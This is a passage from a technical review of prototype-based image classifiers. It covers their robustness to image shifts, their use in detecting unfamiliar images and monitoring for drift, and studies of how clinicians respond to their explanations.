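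diversity loss = exp(−α × Σ ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖²)

Pixels outside the winning crop cannot affect the match. Within the crop, the explanation still relies on relevance propagation to show which pixels mattered. Meinert and colleagues compared the design with others on full bird photographs, using a version of the consistency score that covers the five strongest prototypes in each image:

| Design | Accuracy | Highlight's overlap with the bird | Highlight's overlap with the background | Consistency |
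|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 63.5% | 21.6% | 55.7% | 63.9% |
| PIP-Net | 71.8% | 9.9% | 77.2% | 45.6% |
| ProtoMask | 73.0% | 42.6% | 29.6% | 6.1% |

ProtoMask is the most accurate of the three, and its highlights cover more of the bird and less of the background, but its prototypes rarely match one part consistently. The main cause seems to be inconsistent segmentation. SAM2 may outline the head in one photograph and only the whole bird in the next, and on average an outline had a true counterpart in only about 9% of the other images of its species. Many prototypes therefore represent most of the bird. A user can be sure that the evidence came from inside the crop, but learns little from being told that one bird looks like another.

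Meinert and colleagues didn't test the design under a shift. It should resist a new background better than ProtoPNet, since a crop of the bird contains little background. But the segmentation model is another component that can fail. If fog hides the outline of the head, no crop of the head reaches the prototypes, and the best remaining match may be a crop of something else.

People can supply the outlines instead. IAIA-BL, a prototype network for breast lesions in mammograms, adds a penalty for activation outside the regions that radiologists marked as relevant in some of the training images. This also discourages matches with unnoticed artefacts, as long as they lie outside the marked regions. ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss requires less annotation, because the annotator marks only the patches that a prototype has wrongly used. However, it can penalise only the faults that the annotator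 has seen.

Both penalties act during training. An X-ray from a new hospital has no markings, so the network applies whatever it has learned. ProtoPDebug's better results on outside X-rays, described earlier, suggest that its corrections partly carried over.

### Keeping a prototype's meaning across image styles

Many studies of distribution shift use images of the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. A wheel prototype should match wheels in every style. In domain generalisation, the network trains without any images in the style used for testing. In domain adaptation, it trains on unlabelled images in that style along with labelled images in the old one.

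Schmidt (2021), in *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification*, applied a ProtoPNet to images of seven classes in four styles, training on three and testing on the fourth. In some of the networks, one or two prototypes of a class were far from the rest, while many of the others lay close together. Schmidt concluded that such a network relied on only a few of its prototypes. Sharing one set of prototypes across styles was always more accurate than giving each style its own.

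Schmidt's remedy, ProDrop, sets the activations of the correct class's strongest prototypes to zero during training, so the network has to classify the image with its remaining prototypes. It does this only for images the network already classifies confidently, and it keeps the usual classification, cluster and separation losses. ProDrop improved accuracy but spread the prototypes out only marginally. It averaged 82.1% accuracy on the unseen style, the same as a method in the thesis that hides important image regions during training and uses no prototypes.

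Even well-separated prototypes might not have matched different parts, since Carretero and colleagues later found that prototypes at right angles to each other could still peak in the same cell. Schmidt's distances describe how prototypes are arranged in feature space, but not whether a prototype that matches an ear in photographs also matches an ear in sketches.

Gao, Ma and Xu (2023), in *Learning Transferable Conceptual Prototypes for Interpretable Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, let the prototypes learn from both styles. Their objective adds two terms to the classification loss. One pushes the final-layer weights between a class and other classes' prototypes towards zero. The other pulls image patches towards prototypes of their own class and away from the rest:

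discrimination loss = exp(b + ηb′) / exp(a + ηa′)

Here a is the similarity to prototypes of the right class in the old style, b is the similarity to prototypes of wrong classes, and a′ and b′ are the same quantities in the new style. The patch used in projection can come from either style.

Images in the new style have no labels, so the network uses its own predictions. It accepts a prediction only if altered copies of the image pass three checks: the network is at least 97% confident, most copies get the same class, and for most copies the strongest prototype belongs to that class. On a set of everyday objects in four styles, Gao and colleagues tried the checks separately and together:

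| Checks used to accept a prediction | Average accuracy in the new style |
|---|---|
| No learning from predictions | 71.0% |
| Strongest prototype only | 65.1% |
| Same class only | 70.0% |
| Confidence only | 72.8% |
| All three | 74.3% |

The prototype check made the network worse when used alone. A strongest match that stays within an image's predicted class is therefore poor evidence that the class is right. The check also doesn't test which prototype of the class is strongest, so a copy passes even if its strongest match has changed from a wheel prototype to a seat prototype.

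The prototypes themselves added little accuracy. The method still reached 73.4% without the discrimination loss and the weight penalty. Their main benefit would be a better explanation, but the only evidence for this is example pictures. One prototype for aeroplanes highlights the fuselage in both computer-generated and real images, and others highlight wheels, legs or tails. The display shows patches from both styles side by side so that users can judge whether a prototype has kept its meaning, but Gao and colleagues don't measure how often it does.

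### Checking concepts while the network is in use

*TIDE* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2024) directly supervises the location of each concept and needs images in only one style. It stores a reference vector for each concept and compares new images with these vectors, but it isn't strictly a prototype network because an ordinary classifier produces its class score.

No existing dataset marked the concepts in these images, so the researchers generated the labels by machine. GPT-3.5, a language model, listed stable features of each class, such as a cat's whiskers, ears and eyes. An image generator then drew one example per class, and its internal attention maps showed where each feature was. By comparing the generator's features for this drawing with those for real images, the software found the corresponding regions there. Training uses only concepts that overlap with regions an ordinary classifier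 already relies on. It then adds two losses:

location loss = average over concepts of ‖S − G‖²

concept loss = max(0, d(v, v⁺) − d(v, v⁻) + α)

S is the network's heatmap for a concept, and G is the machine-generated map. The vectors v and v⁺ describe the same concept in an image and in an altered copy, while v⁻ describes a different concept. The distance between two vectors is d. The second loss is zero when v is farther from v⁻ than from v⁺ by at least α.

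After training, the network stores the average vector of each concept. When it classifies a new image, it compares the vectors for the predicted class's concepts with these averages. In one example, the network misclassifies a person as a guitar. The image has no strings or knobs, and the heatmaps for those concepts land on the person's legs or the background. The vectors from those regions are far from the stored averages, so the software hides the region that led to the prediction and classifies the image again. It repeats this until the vectors are close enough to the averages for the predicted class. If it reaches a set number of attempts first, it returns to the original prediction.

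Agarwal and colleagues report that TIDE beat the previous best methods by an average of 12% on four benchmarks. The check is also close to what users of prototype explanations need, because it examines the evidence even when the predicted class may be right. But if a sketch's eyes are drawn so differently that their vectors are far from the stored average, the software may reject a correct prediction and replace it with a wrong one.

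The heatmaps come from Grad-CAM, which estimates after the fact which regions influenced an output. The classifier doesn't compute its class score by adding up concept matches, so a heatmap on the beak would not prove that the beak decided the class. TIDE trains for heatmaps in sensible locations, but it lacks the direct link between displayed matches and class score that a prototype network has.

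### Fixed features and a learned codebook

*ProtoQuant* keeps a pretrained backbone frozen and learns only the vectors that stand for visual concepts. In the first stage, the software assigns each cell's feature vector z to the codebook vector c with the highest cosine similarity, and then moves c to reduce

codebook loss = average over cells of ‖z − c‖²

This stage needs no labels. The loss is lowest when each codebook vector is the average of the cells assigned to it, so the method works much like clustering. The second stage trains a final layer that adds up the concepts' scores for each class.

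Freezing the backbone nearly halved the training time per epoch and reduced accuracy only slightly. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional backbone, the network classified 87.6% of birds correctly, compared with 88.4% for the same backbone without prototypes. But the network drew its evidence from many concepts. When each class could use only its ten most important concepts, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and it recovered to 86.1% only after further training.

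Its activations changed very little in the benchmark that alters pixels outside the highlighted region. With the transformer backbone, accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 84.9%, although the boxes moved a lot, as described earlier. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, activations fell by 6.8%, the boxes changed by 11.7%, and accuracy fell from 87.9% to 86.2%.

Steady activations don't guarantee a consistent meaning, because a codebook vector can respond reliably to a mixture of heads and wings. ProtoQuant's purity score for bird parts was 0.47, about the same as ProtoPNet's 0.46. The original PIP-Net, which uses a finer grid and adjusts its backbone, reached 0.93.

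Because the backbone is frozen, this training doesn't make it less sensitive to fog or a new scanner. The feature vectors of a shifted image move exactly as far as they would have in the original classifier. Freezing preserves any robustness the pretrained features already have, which training on a small dataset might damage, but the codebook can't correct features that aren't robust.

Raut and Huber (2026) keep ProtoPNet's design but change its feature space by adding a variational autoencoder after the backbone, which encourages a smoother arrangement of the feature vectors. On bird images, this gave higher consistency and stability than most earlier designs, with competitive accuracy. Like ProtoQuant's results, these are evidence of steadier prototypes on a familiar dataset, but they don't establish how the prototypes behave on images from a new source.

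### Which changes the tests covered

The methods tested on the most realistic shifts have the weakest evidence about their matches:

| Method | Change in the test | Effect on classification | Evidence about the matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioProtoPNet with adversarial training | Field recordings | Mean precision rose from 0.38 to 0.42 | More stable under targeted noise |
| ProtoPDebug | X-rays from new sources | F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 | Not measured on the new X-rays |
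| Gao and colleagues' shared prototypes | New image styles | Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.3% with learning from predictions | Example pictures |
| ProDrop | New image styles | 82.1% accuracy | Distances between prototypes |
| TIDE | New image styles | 12% better on average than earlier methods | Example heatmaps |
| PINet | Random noise | 80.4% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for Huang and colleagues' network | Parts much more consistent |
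| ProtoQuant | Altered pixels outside the box | Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.7 points | Steady activations, less steady boxes |
| ProtoMask | None | Not tested | Parts inconsistent even on ordinary images |

Only PINet's test combines a change to the whole image with human part annotations. That test supports using PINet against random noise, but a new hospital or a new image style changes much more than noise does. For those shifts, the evidence is about accuracy, which can improve without better prototypes. The bird-sound backbone gained almost as much without prototypes as with them, and Gao and colleagues' prototype losses contributed less than one point of their method's gain.

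Agarwal and colleagues' machine-generated maps could help close this gap. They cover the everyday-object images that Gao and colleagues used and the four-style dataset that Schmidt used. Researchers could therefore check whether a prototype matches the same concept in photographs, paintings and sketches, and count the matches separately for correctly classified images. The maps will contain errors, especially in styles unlike the generated examples, so researchers would first have to compare a sample with human annotations.

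## Detecting shifted images and withholding the explanation

No training method prepares a network for every change in its images, so researchers have also looked for ways to recognise images that a network can't handle. If an image matches none of the prototypes well, the software can withhold both the class and the explanation. *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020) used this idea early on, taking an image's highest similarities to the prototypes to score how unusual the image was.

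### Scores near zero for every class

On PIP-Net's scoring sheet, a class's total stays near zero unless some of its prototypes appear in the image. In an invented example, the prototype for a Siamese cat's dark mask has a presence score of 0.9 and a weight of 8, and the prototype for its blue eyes has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 5, for a total of 11.2. In a photograph of a car, the same prototypes might have presence scores of 0.02 and 0.05, for a total of 0.41.

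Softmax would hide this difference. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, it turns scores of 0.12, 0.65 and 0.21 into probabilities of 26%, 45% and 29%, which look like ordinary uncertainty between three classes. PIP-Net applies softmax to the class scores only during training, after converting each class total s into

score = log(s² + 1)

This formula keeps a total of zero at zero. Batch normalisation, a more common way to rescale scores, could make it nonzero.

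Nauta and colleagues set a rejection threshold for each class so that the network accepts 95% of familiar images. They then measured the share of images from an unrelated dataset that it wrongly accepted. That share ranged from 0.9% for photographs of cars to 12.9% for photographs of birds, both with a network trained on cats and dogs.

### A failed replication

Baniecki and Biecek got very different results in 2025. They trained PIP-Nets with three backbones on skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on photographs of birds. On average, the networks accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar, even with thresholds more favourable than the 95% rule, and they never abstained.

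Baniecki and Biecek report this as a failure to reproduce the 2023 detection rates, but they tested medical networks, while the original test used birds, cars and pets. The original rates could still be right for those datasets. The newer result is more relevant to a hospital, and a skin-lesion classifier that accepts a photo of a bird is unlikely to detect subtler problems.

The threshold rule may be part of the cause. If more than 5% of familiar skin images have a total of zero for their class, the threshold for that class has to be zero, and every image passes.

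Competition between PIP-Net's prototypes may also contribute, because each cell must be assigned to one prototype or split among several. With a ConvNeXt backbone, the grid has 676 cells, and a bird photograph gets near-zero totals only if every one is assigned to prototypes that have no weight or is split thinly among many. A single patch of smooth brown feathers that resembles skin could prevent that.

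The hip X-ray experiment showed that medical PIP-Nets can give zero scores, but the images were familiar and the researchers had removed the evidence by hand.

Neither a reply from Nauta and colleagues nor a later replication on the original datasets seems to have appeared.

### Prototypes as distributions

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture of Gaussian-distributed Prototypes with Generative Modelling*, proposed MGProto, which treats each prototype as the centre of a bell-shaped distribution of feature vectors. With the spread they chose, the likelihood of a cell at squared distance d² from a prototype simplifies to

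likelihood = exp(−πd²)

A perfect match has a likelihood of 1, and a squared distance of 0.5 gives 0.21. For each class, the network calculates a weighted average of every prototype's highest likelihood in the image. It adds these averages over all classes to get a familiarity score and rejects images that score below a threshold.

The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each design wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar ones:

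| Training images | Unfamiliar images | PIP-Net | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| Birds | Pets | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9% | 0.08% |

The PIP-Net figures in Wang and colleagues' comparison are identical to the ones from 2023. They were probably copied, so they don't count as a replication.

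On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, MGProto wrongly accepted almost one in four unfamiliar images (23.8% on average). This is competitive with twelve specialised detectors, whose rates ranged from 21.5% to 59.0%.

The familiarity score adds up contributions from all 200 species, so poor matches can make up most of it. A photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow scores 2.43 and passes, while one of a keeshond, a breed of dog, scores 1.50 and fails. The sparrow's own species contributes only 0.89 to its score. The other 199 contribute 1.54, about as much as all 200 contribute for the dog. If a shift raised every species' contribution by 0.005, the dog would score 2.50 and pass, even though nothing in the picture closely matched a prototype.

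MGProto's matches also move under noise. With a VGG-19 backbone, its stability score was 47.0%, so the body parts around a match changed in more than half of cases. The familiarity score would be a useful warning if it dropped in those cases, but the detection tests on cars and pets can't show whether it does.

### Deviations from typical evidence

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a network reached its prediction in the usual way. Its method, PCX, explains ordinary classifiers after the fact. PCX treats each of a network's internal features as a concept and calculates how much it contributed to the predicted class. It then compares these contributions with the typical patterns for training images of that class. In one example, a prediction of "flamingo" relies more on water and less on the colour red than usual.

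Dreyer and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a method scores a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. For networks trained on birds, PCX averaged 98.0% on images from unrelated datasets, compared with 92.0% for a method based on softmax probabilities. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an existing method did slightly better than PCX.

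A harder test used animals from the same family as the familiar ones, such as other kinds of cat. The AUC was 71% to 83%, depending on the backbone, when PCX used each concept's contribution to the class, but only 54% to 58% when it used the concepts' maximum activations. A feature can be active without affecting the class, so much of the activation is irrelevant to the prediction. In a prototype network, the closest equivalent to a contribution is activation multiplied by weight, which may therefore be better to monitor than activation alone.

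PCX can also treat a flaw in what the network learned as typical evidence for a class. The network classified a blurred photograph from an unrelated dataset as a Windsor tie, and PCX accepted the photograph. Many training images of ties had low resolution, so the network had learned to associate blur with that class. For such a network, a shift that blurs images could make a wrong prediction look more normal.

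*Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several newer prototype-based detectors, including SPROD, which suppresses spurious features and might help with such shortcuts. These methods mostly refine a representative of a whole class, so they don't check whether a head prototype matched a head.

### Why a new scanner is harder to detect

The more an unfamiliar image resembles the training images, the harder it is to detect. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* showed this with a ProtoPNet trained on 150 bird species, using each image's distance to the nearest prototype to detect unfamiliar images. The AUC was 95.8% for photographs of house numbers but only 69.1% for 50 bird species that the network had never seen.

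A familiar disease on a new scanner may be harder still, because the anatomy is the same and the prototypes have plenty to match. In an invented example, a prototype of a lung nodule meets the same patient on two scanners:

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity at the nodule | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Similarity where two ribs cross | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Activation (the higher of the two) | 3.0 | 3.1 |

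The match moves from the nodule to the ribs, but the activation rises slightly, so a rule that rejects weak matches accepts the image. Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern with noise that moved a head prototype's match to a bird's stomach. MGProto can also miss such a move because it keeps the highest likelihood wherever it occurs, and ProtoTTA's filter for strong matches can miss it too.

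If a new scanner lowers all similarities by the same amount, the rule may make the opposite error and reject the image, even though every match stays in the right place.

Le and colleagues warn that a change of scanner can force a network to match an image with an unrelated prototype. Of the 101 medical studies they analysed in detail, only four propose networks that can reject unknown inputs, and only one of these gives explanations based on image parts. One method, OAMPL, generates difficult artificial examples of unknown inputs during training and pushes them away from the known prototypes. This approach is better suited to catching an unknown disease than a known disease that looks different on a new machine.

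### Monitoring without labels

Averaging over many images can reveal a shift that is too small to detect in one. Suppose a prototype's activation averages 2.4 on the old scanner, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.2 on the new one. A single activation of 2.2 would be normal on the old scanner. But the average over 400 images has a standard error of 0.025, so a drop of 0.2 is eight standard errors.

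An operator could store reference values from images on which experts have checked the explanations, then compare recent images with them. None of these comparisons needs a diagnosis for the new images:

| What to monitor | Comparison with the reference images | Possible harmless cause of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Activation levels | The distribution of each prototype's activations | Lower contrast that leaves the matches in place |
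| Which prototypes respond | How often each prototype is among the main contributors to the predicted class | A disease or subtype has become more common |
| Where they respond | How often each prototype matches in each region of the image | Radiographers position patients differently |

The third comparison is the only one that directly addresses misplaced matches. One way to measure the change is

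location shift = ½ × Σ |q − q′|

where q and q′ are the shares of a prototype's matches in a region before and after the change, and the sum covers all regions. If a prototype used to match in the lungs in 90% of images, at the heart in 6% and at the image border in 4%, and the shares are now 65%, 10% and 25%, the location shift is 25%. If the patients and their positioning are comparable, at least a quarter of the matches have changed region. The true share could be higher, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. A move from a nodule to a nearby rib would not register at all, since both are in the lung region.

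Checking the position of a match works best for images with a standard layout, such as chest X-rays. A bird can be anywhere in a photograph, so where the match falls reveals little.

For a single image, software could measure how much closer the best-matching cell is to the prototype than the next-best cell. In the earlier fog example, this gap for the head prototype was 0.68 on the clear photograph but only 0.16 in fog. The comparison should exclude cells right next to the best one, since they often have similar features. A small gap means that the prototype could easily have matched a different location, but a large gap doesn't prove that it matched the right one.

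Monitoring every prototype separately would cause many false alarms. With 2,000 prototypes and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 100 would trigger false alarms each period even if nothing had changed. The operator would need a stricter limit for each prototype or one score that combines all the prototypes.

Someone with access to training could also defeat such monitoring. Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets to change their prediction whenever a small patch appeared in a corner of the image, while keeping the explanation close to the original. The patch changed the predicted class in 75% to 91% of images, depending on the dataset and backbone. In one example, the only visible change to the explanation was an extra, plausible-looking prototype.

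The detection experiments by Nauta, Wang, Dreyer and their colleagues all used single images from unrelated datasets or unfamiliar classes, so they don't show how soon monitoring would detect a switch to a new scanner. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that tracking typical patterns of evidence during training might help detect drift, but don't test this.

The choice of measure matters too. Activation consistency stayed above 80% on *ProtoTTA*'s severely corrupted bird images, so an alarm set to go off below 80% would not have gone off, despite the large loss of accuracy. The measure also requires a clean version of each image, which a hospital wouldn't have.

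A hospital could test a monitoring system by replaying its own archived images from before and after a known scanner replacement. It could count the false alarms before the replacement and how many images the system took to raise an alarm afterwards. Radiologists would have to mark the relevant structures in a sample of images to establish whether the alarms coincided with misplaced matches.

### What to withhold

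Even a good detector can leave people with many familiar images to examine themselves. Suppose 1% of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector rejects 90% of those along with 5% of the familiar ones. It rejects 90 unfamiliar images and 495 familiar ones, so only about 15% of the rejected images are unfamiliar. Someone has to examine all 585 without the network's help.

Software could instead hide only the weak matches and still show the predicted class. In ProtoPNet, that would make the explanation less complete, because hidden matches still count towards the class total. To avoid this, the software would also have to remove the hidden matches from the total, and give no class if the remaining evidence was too weak.

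An alarm based on many images doesn't identify which explanations are wrong. The operator could suspend explanations for all images from the affected scanner until experts have checked a sample. The predicted classes would have to be checked separately against confirmed diagnoses.

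## How clinicians and other users respond to prototype explanations

Once the software shows an explanation, only the person looking at it can catch a wrong match. No published study seems to have measured how often people notice a wrong match when the predicted class is right. Related studies have tested whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones by looking at the matches, and whether clinicians make better decisions with prototype explanations than without them.

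### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 paid participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. They compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with GradCAM and BagNet, which explain a class with a heatmap. The networks in the main comparison classified birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

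In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was right. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The last column covers only images that the network classified correctly:

| Method | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked out of four |
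|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. Its explanations still helped a little, since the gap between the first two columns is larger for ProtoPNet than for any other method. If a network is right on 80% of images and a user accepts only the predictions they believe, ProtoPNet's figures imply that 15.5% of the accepted predictions would be wrong, compared with 20% if the user accepted every prediction. However, about 70% of the rejected predictions would have been right.

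Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues calculated rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither statistically significant, and concluded that people and the network judge similarity differently. But they were looking for a negative correlation, presumably because the closest match has rank 1, so both figures lean towards agreement. The p-values are also consistent with only ten data points, too few to distinguish strong agreement from none. Hoffmann and colleagues' example of a head prototype matching a stomach is better evidence that people and the network judge similarity differently.

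*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these tests. People differ widely when they put a number on a vague idea such as similarity, and the interface hid the activations, which the network uses. Participants might have done better if they had known that one match scored 6 and another 0.6, but a high activation can also make a wrong match more convincing.

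The tests also don't address wrong matches directly. In the first task, doubting a correct prediction counted as a mistake, even if the participant doubted it because they noticed a head prototype matched to foliage.

People still valued explanations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

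### Confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues attribute users' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already expects. Prototype displays encourage this bias because they show the user a predicted class and a pair of patches that are supposed to look alike, and the user then looks for something the patches have in common. Two small patches nearly always share a colour, an edge or a texture. Baniecki and Biecek warn that this bias can keep users from noticing even that a network's bird prototypes come from photographs of cars.

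Showing only the predicted class's prototypes makes the bias worse, because the user never sees how well the other classes matched. Kim and colleagues gave participants four options partly to counter this, so that they had to compare explanations instead of approving one.

A wrong match is easier to spot on a bird than in most medical images. Almost anyone can see that a box is on a bird's stomach and not its head, because the parts are few, distinct and in a familiar arrangement. A microscope image of tissue may contain hundreds of similar-looking glands and no obvious landmarks, and a small crop removes the little context there is. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which applied ProtoPNet to breast masses, notes that people without a background in the task can hardly judge such explanations and may find them misleading.

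Expertise may not be enough to judge a match in ultrasound. One clinician who tested a prototype network on fetal scans said some boxes were in a part of the skull with too much artefact for anyone to analyse by eye, "but maybe the algorithm can". A user who thinks this way has no grounds for rejecting any match. But some faults are easy to see in any image, such as a box on a printed text marker.

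### Sonographers estimating the age of a fetus

In the most detailed study of prototype explanations in medicine, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from ultrasound images of the fetal head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so estimating age from appearance alone was new to them.

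The researchers adapted ProtoPNet to sort images into 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide. They removed small weights so that the four prototypes on display accounted for 80% of the network's evidence on average, up from 42%. Each participant judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, first without help, then with the network's estimate, and finally with its estimate and explanation.

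To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated

weight of advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − network's estimate)

A value of 0 means the participant ignored the network, and 1 means they adopted its estimate. Reliance counted as appropriate if the participant moved towards the network's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or didn't move towards it when it wasn't closer.

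| | No help | Network's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the network's age range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

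The estimates clearly helped. Adding explanations raised confidence slightly but had no statistically significant effect on error, reliance or trust. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a useful effect. Participants' error fell by an average of 1.4 days, with a margin of error of about 3 days, so the true effect could be anywhere from an improvement of more than four days to a worsening of almost two. Everyone also completed the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

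Individuals differed much more than the averages suggest. With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. These four show how differently people reacted:

| Participant | Answers within the network's range, before and after explanations | Change in average error | View of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
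| 0 | 49% to 98% | 7.1 days better | Saw where the network was looking and trusted it more |
| 1 | 29% to 37% | 7.1 days better | Useful pointers, but occasionally "completely off" |
| 6 | 100% to 100% | 0.4 days worse | Not needed if the network is known to be accurate |
| 8 | 97% to 69% | 4.4 days worse | Lost interest and stopped looking at the predictions |

Age, experience and prior attitudes to AI did not predict who would benefit from the explanations. Participants who afterwards called them helpful had generally improved; the correlation between perceived helpfulness and change in error was −0.74.

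Some clinicians noticed apparent mismatches. Participant 5, whose error hardly changed, wrote that the heatmaps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image". Participant 3 couldn't understand why some explanations showed fetuses of completely different ages. This may not have been a fault, because Nicolson and colleagues had let prototypes contribute to several age ranges. An explanation can therefore look wrong because the user doesn't know how the network works. No participant had used heatmaps to analyse images before.

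Participant 8's reaction had a drawback, because the network was good at this task. Working alone, it had an average error of 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' even when they had its help. A clinician who stops consulting such a network because its explanations look odd loses accurate advice.

### When the network is wrong

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) found, in a study with six radiologists, that prototypes made wrong predictions more persuasive. The study used Proto-Caps, a network that judges whether a lung nodule is malignant from named attributes such as its roundness and the sharpness of its margin. The radiologists assessed 36 nodules. For 12 of them, they saw only the prediction. For another 12, they also saw a score for each attribute, and for the last 12, they saw both a score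 and an example nodule for each attribute.

The researchers chose the cases so that the network was wrong on half of them. When it was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were less accurate with both than with the prediction alone, though scores without prototypes did little harm. Their confidence in the network also tended to rise in these cases as it gave more explanation.

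This evidence is limited because each form of explanation was shown with a different set of nodules, and the network was wrong on only six in each set. The radiologists also saw a single flat slice instead of the usual three-dimensional scan, which may have made them more willing to defer. They still rated the explanations fairly well, and four of the six thought the prototypes made their work easier.

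A study of brain recordings had a much more positive result. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, asked eight medical professionals to classify 100 recordings into six types, once with a prototype network's help and once without, two weeks apart. Half of those invited were to start with help and half without, which separates the effect of the help from that of practice better than a fixed order does. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. But the screen showed a matching example alongside a bar chart of the predicted classes, so the improvement could have come entirely from the predictions. In the gestational-age study, predictions alone produced most of the benefit.

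The wider literature on explanations in medicine is just as mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened performance in two.

### Whether anyone tested shifted images or wrong explanations

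None of these prototype studies compared familiar images with shifted ones, and none deliberately inserted wrong matches. Nicolson and colleagues came closest to testing a shift. They used images from the INTERBIO-21st collection, and Le and colleagues list the study among the few that tested a prototype network on data from a source it had not trained on. But participants saw no images from the original source, so the results don't show whether the new source made the explanations worse or harder to judge. Barnett and colleagues tested their network on recordings from a second hospital but showed participants only recordings from the first.

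The best evidence about wrong explanations comes from heatmaps and text. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, showed chest X-rays to 85 doctors and medical students, with advice that was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. This allowed the researchers to separate bad explanations from bad advice:

| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
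|---|---|---|
| Poor explanation | Reveals the error | Confuses the user |
| Good explanation | Misleads the user | Convinces the user |

A correct class with a misplaced prototype match belongs in the top right cell. Participants were 4.9 percentage points less accurate than with no explanation when the heatmap and the advice differed in quality, which includes both the confusing and the misleading cases. The radiologists rated whether each explanation was medically correct, not whether it was faithful, so the study can't show what happens when a heatmap looks sensible but doesn't reflect the evidence the model used.

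A similar experiment with prototypes would need images of all four kinds, some from a new scanner. Researchers could ask clinicians whether each match is right before asking for a diagnosis. That would separate clinicians who miss a wrong match from those who notice it but don't know what to do about it.

### When a visible mismatch helps

The argument for showing matches anyway is that a score alone gives an expert nothing to check. A radiologist who sees that a network based a 90% probability of fracture mainly on a splint has a reason to overrule it. *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree*, which describes a prototype tree for chest X-rays, adds that users can trace a mistake to the responsible prototype, and that radiologists can inspect the whole tree before anyone uses it on patients. Kayser and colleagues' results support the first argument,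 since poor heatmaps helped participants recognise wrong advice.

But a wrong match is a good reason to overrule the network only if the clinician is more likely than the network to be right on such images. In the invented case used earlier to define part retention, the strongest prototype missed its part in 340 images, and the network still gave the right class for 200 of them, or 59%. A clinician who overruled it every time would do better only if they were right on more than 59% of those images. An experienced radiologist might be, but the sonographers, working without measurements, would probably have done better to follow the network. It is safer to treat a visible mismatch as a reason for a second reading, without assuming that the prediction is wrong.

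The argument also depends on the explanation being faithful. In Xu-Darme and colleagues' tests, ProtoTree's standard display placed about half of its matches outside the bird, but a more accurate method placed almost all of them on it. An expert who trusted the standard display would have overruled the network because of errors in the display.

### What a hospital would need

Le and colleagues recommend five checks for prototype explanations:

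1. If the network also uses other evidence, does switching off the prototypes change the prediction?
2. Does removing the highlighted region weaken the match?
3. Does removing the prototype change the prediction?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

None of the analysed studies answers all five questions, and none answers both the second and the third. A developer could check the first three before selling a system, but those checks would need to be repeated on the hospital's own images, because a new scanner can change the answers.

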